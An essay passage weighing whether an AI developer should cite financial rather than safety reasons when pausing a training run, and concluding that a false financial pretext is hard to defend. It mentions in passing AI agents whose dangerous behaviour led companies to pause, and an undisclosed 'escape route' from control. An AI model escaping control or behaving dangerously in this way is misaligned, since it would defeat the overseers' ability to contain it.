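Giving financial reasons for a safety pause is most defensible when money really is a second reason. Board members often agree on a decision for different reasons. One director thinks the model might cause a catastrophe, another thinks the training run costs too much, and a third wants more computing capacity for customers. If they all vote to halt the run, a statement that mentions costs is more accurate than one that does not. It also gives shareholders who would dismiss talk of catastrophe a reason they may accept.

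Another financial argument for a pause depends on the danger. Suppose a serious incident would destroy half the value of the company in the example, or $150 billion. Even if the chips stood idle and the pause cost $1.2 billion, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an incident by 0.8 percentage points. Directors can truthfully make this argument to shareholders, and it is close to the business argument that Henry Ford neglected to make. It still holds if cash flow improves, because the possible loss grows as the company becomes more valuable. But it only works if the company admits the danger.

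A company may have good reasons to withhold some details, since publishing an escape route before other developers had closed theirs might help attackers. It could say at first that it had stopped for "security work", give the details privately to regulators and rivals, and publish them later. Security researchers routinely handle software flaws this way. Delaying part of the truth is easier to defend than giving a false financial reason.

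Finally, some executives may think that giving a safety reason would lead the US government to force them to continue, while a financial one would let them pause for six months without interference. If they were right, and the model was dangerous enough, many people would forgive the deception. But the plan depends on hundreds of employees keeping a secret that would be hard to keep at an AI developer in 2026. Staff at the leading companies have already signed a public petition on slowing down, and Jacob Coxon gave a public warning when he left Anthropic.

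### The best case against it

Blaming a safety pause on money would do the most damage outside the company. Other developers were training similar models with similar methods, and Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both traced their agents' behaviour partly to reinforcement learning. If the first company to find a dangerous fault says it has run short of money, the others won't learn about the fault, and may buy the company's unused computing power to train the same kind of model faster.

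A pretext also wastes the pause's political value, because legislators cannot write a rule about a danger that nobody has described to them. When the truth comes out, opponents of regulation can say that even the company did not think the danger worth mentioning. A campaign against wasteful AI spending is already in tension with a warning about powerful AI, so a company caught using one to hide the other would make both harder to believe.

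Giving a financial reason would also make the next pause harder to justify. OpenAI announced a second pause within six weeks of announcing the first because it could say that the same kind of problem had come back. If it had blamed a shortage of cash in August, it would have had to cite a new financial problem in September, when its revenue was growing fast.

These objections mostly disappear when the financial reason is true and comes second. Before publishing anything, a company can check this by asking whether it would have halted the run if the model had behaved perfectly, and whether it would have halted it if the pause had saved no money. If only the safety concern was enough to justify the pause, safety was the reason and the saving was a side benefit. If either reason was enough alone, the company should give both. If neither was, it should say that it acted on the two together. A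 finance-only explanation is accurate only if the saving was enough alone and the safety concern was not, and even then investors would want to know what the model did.
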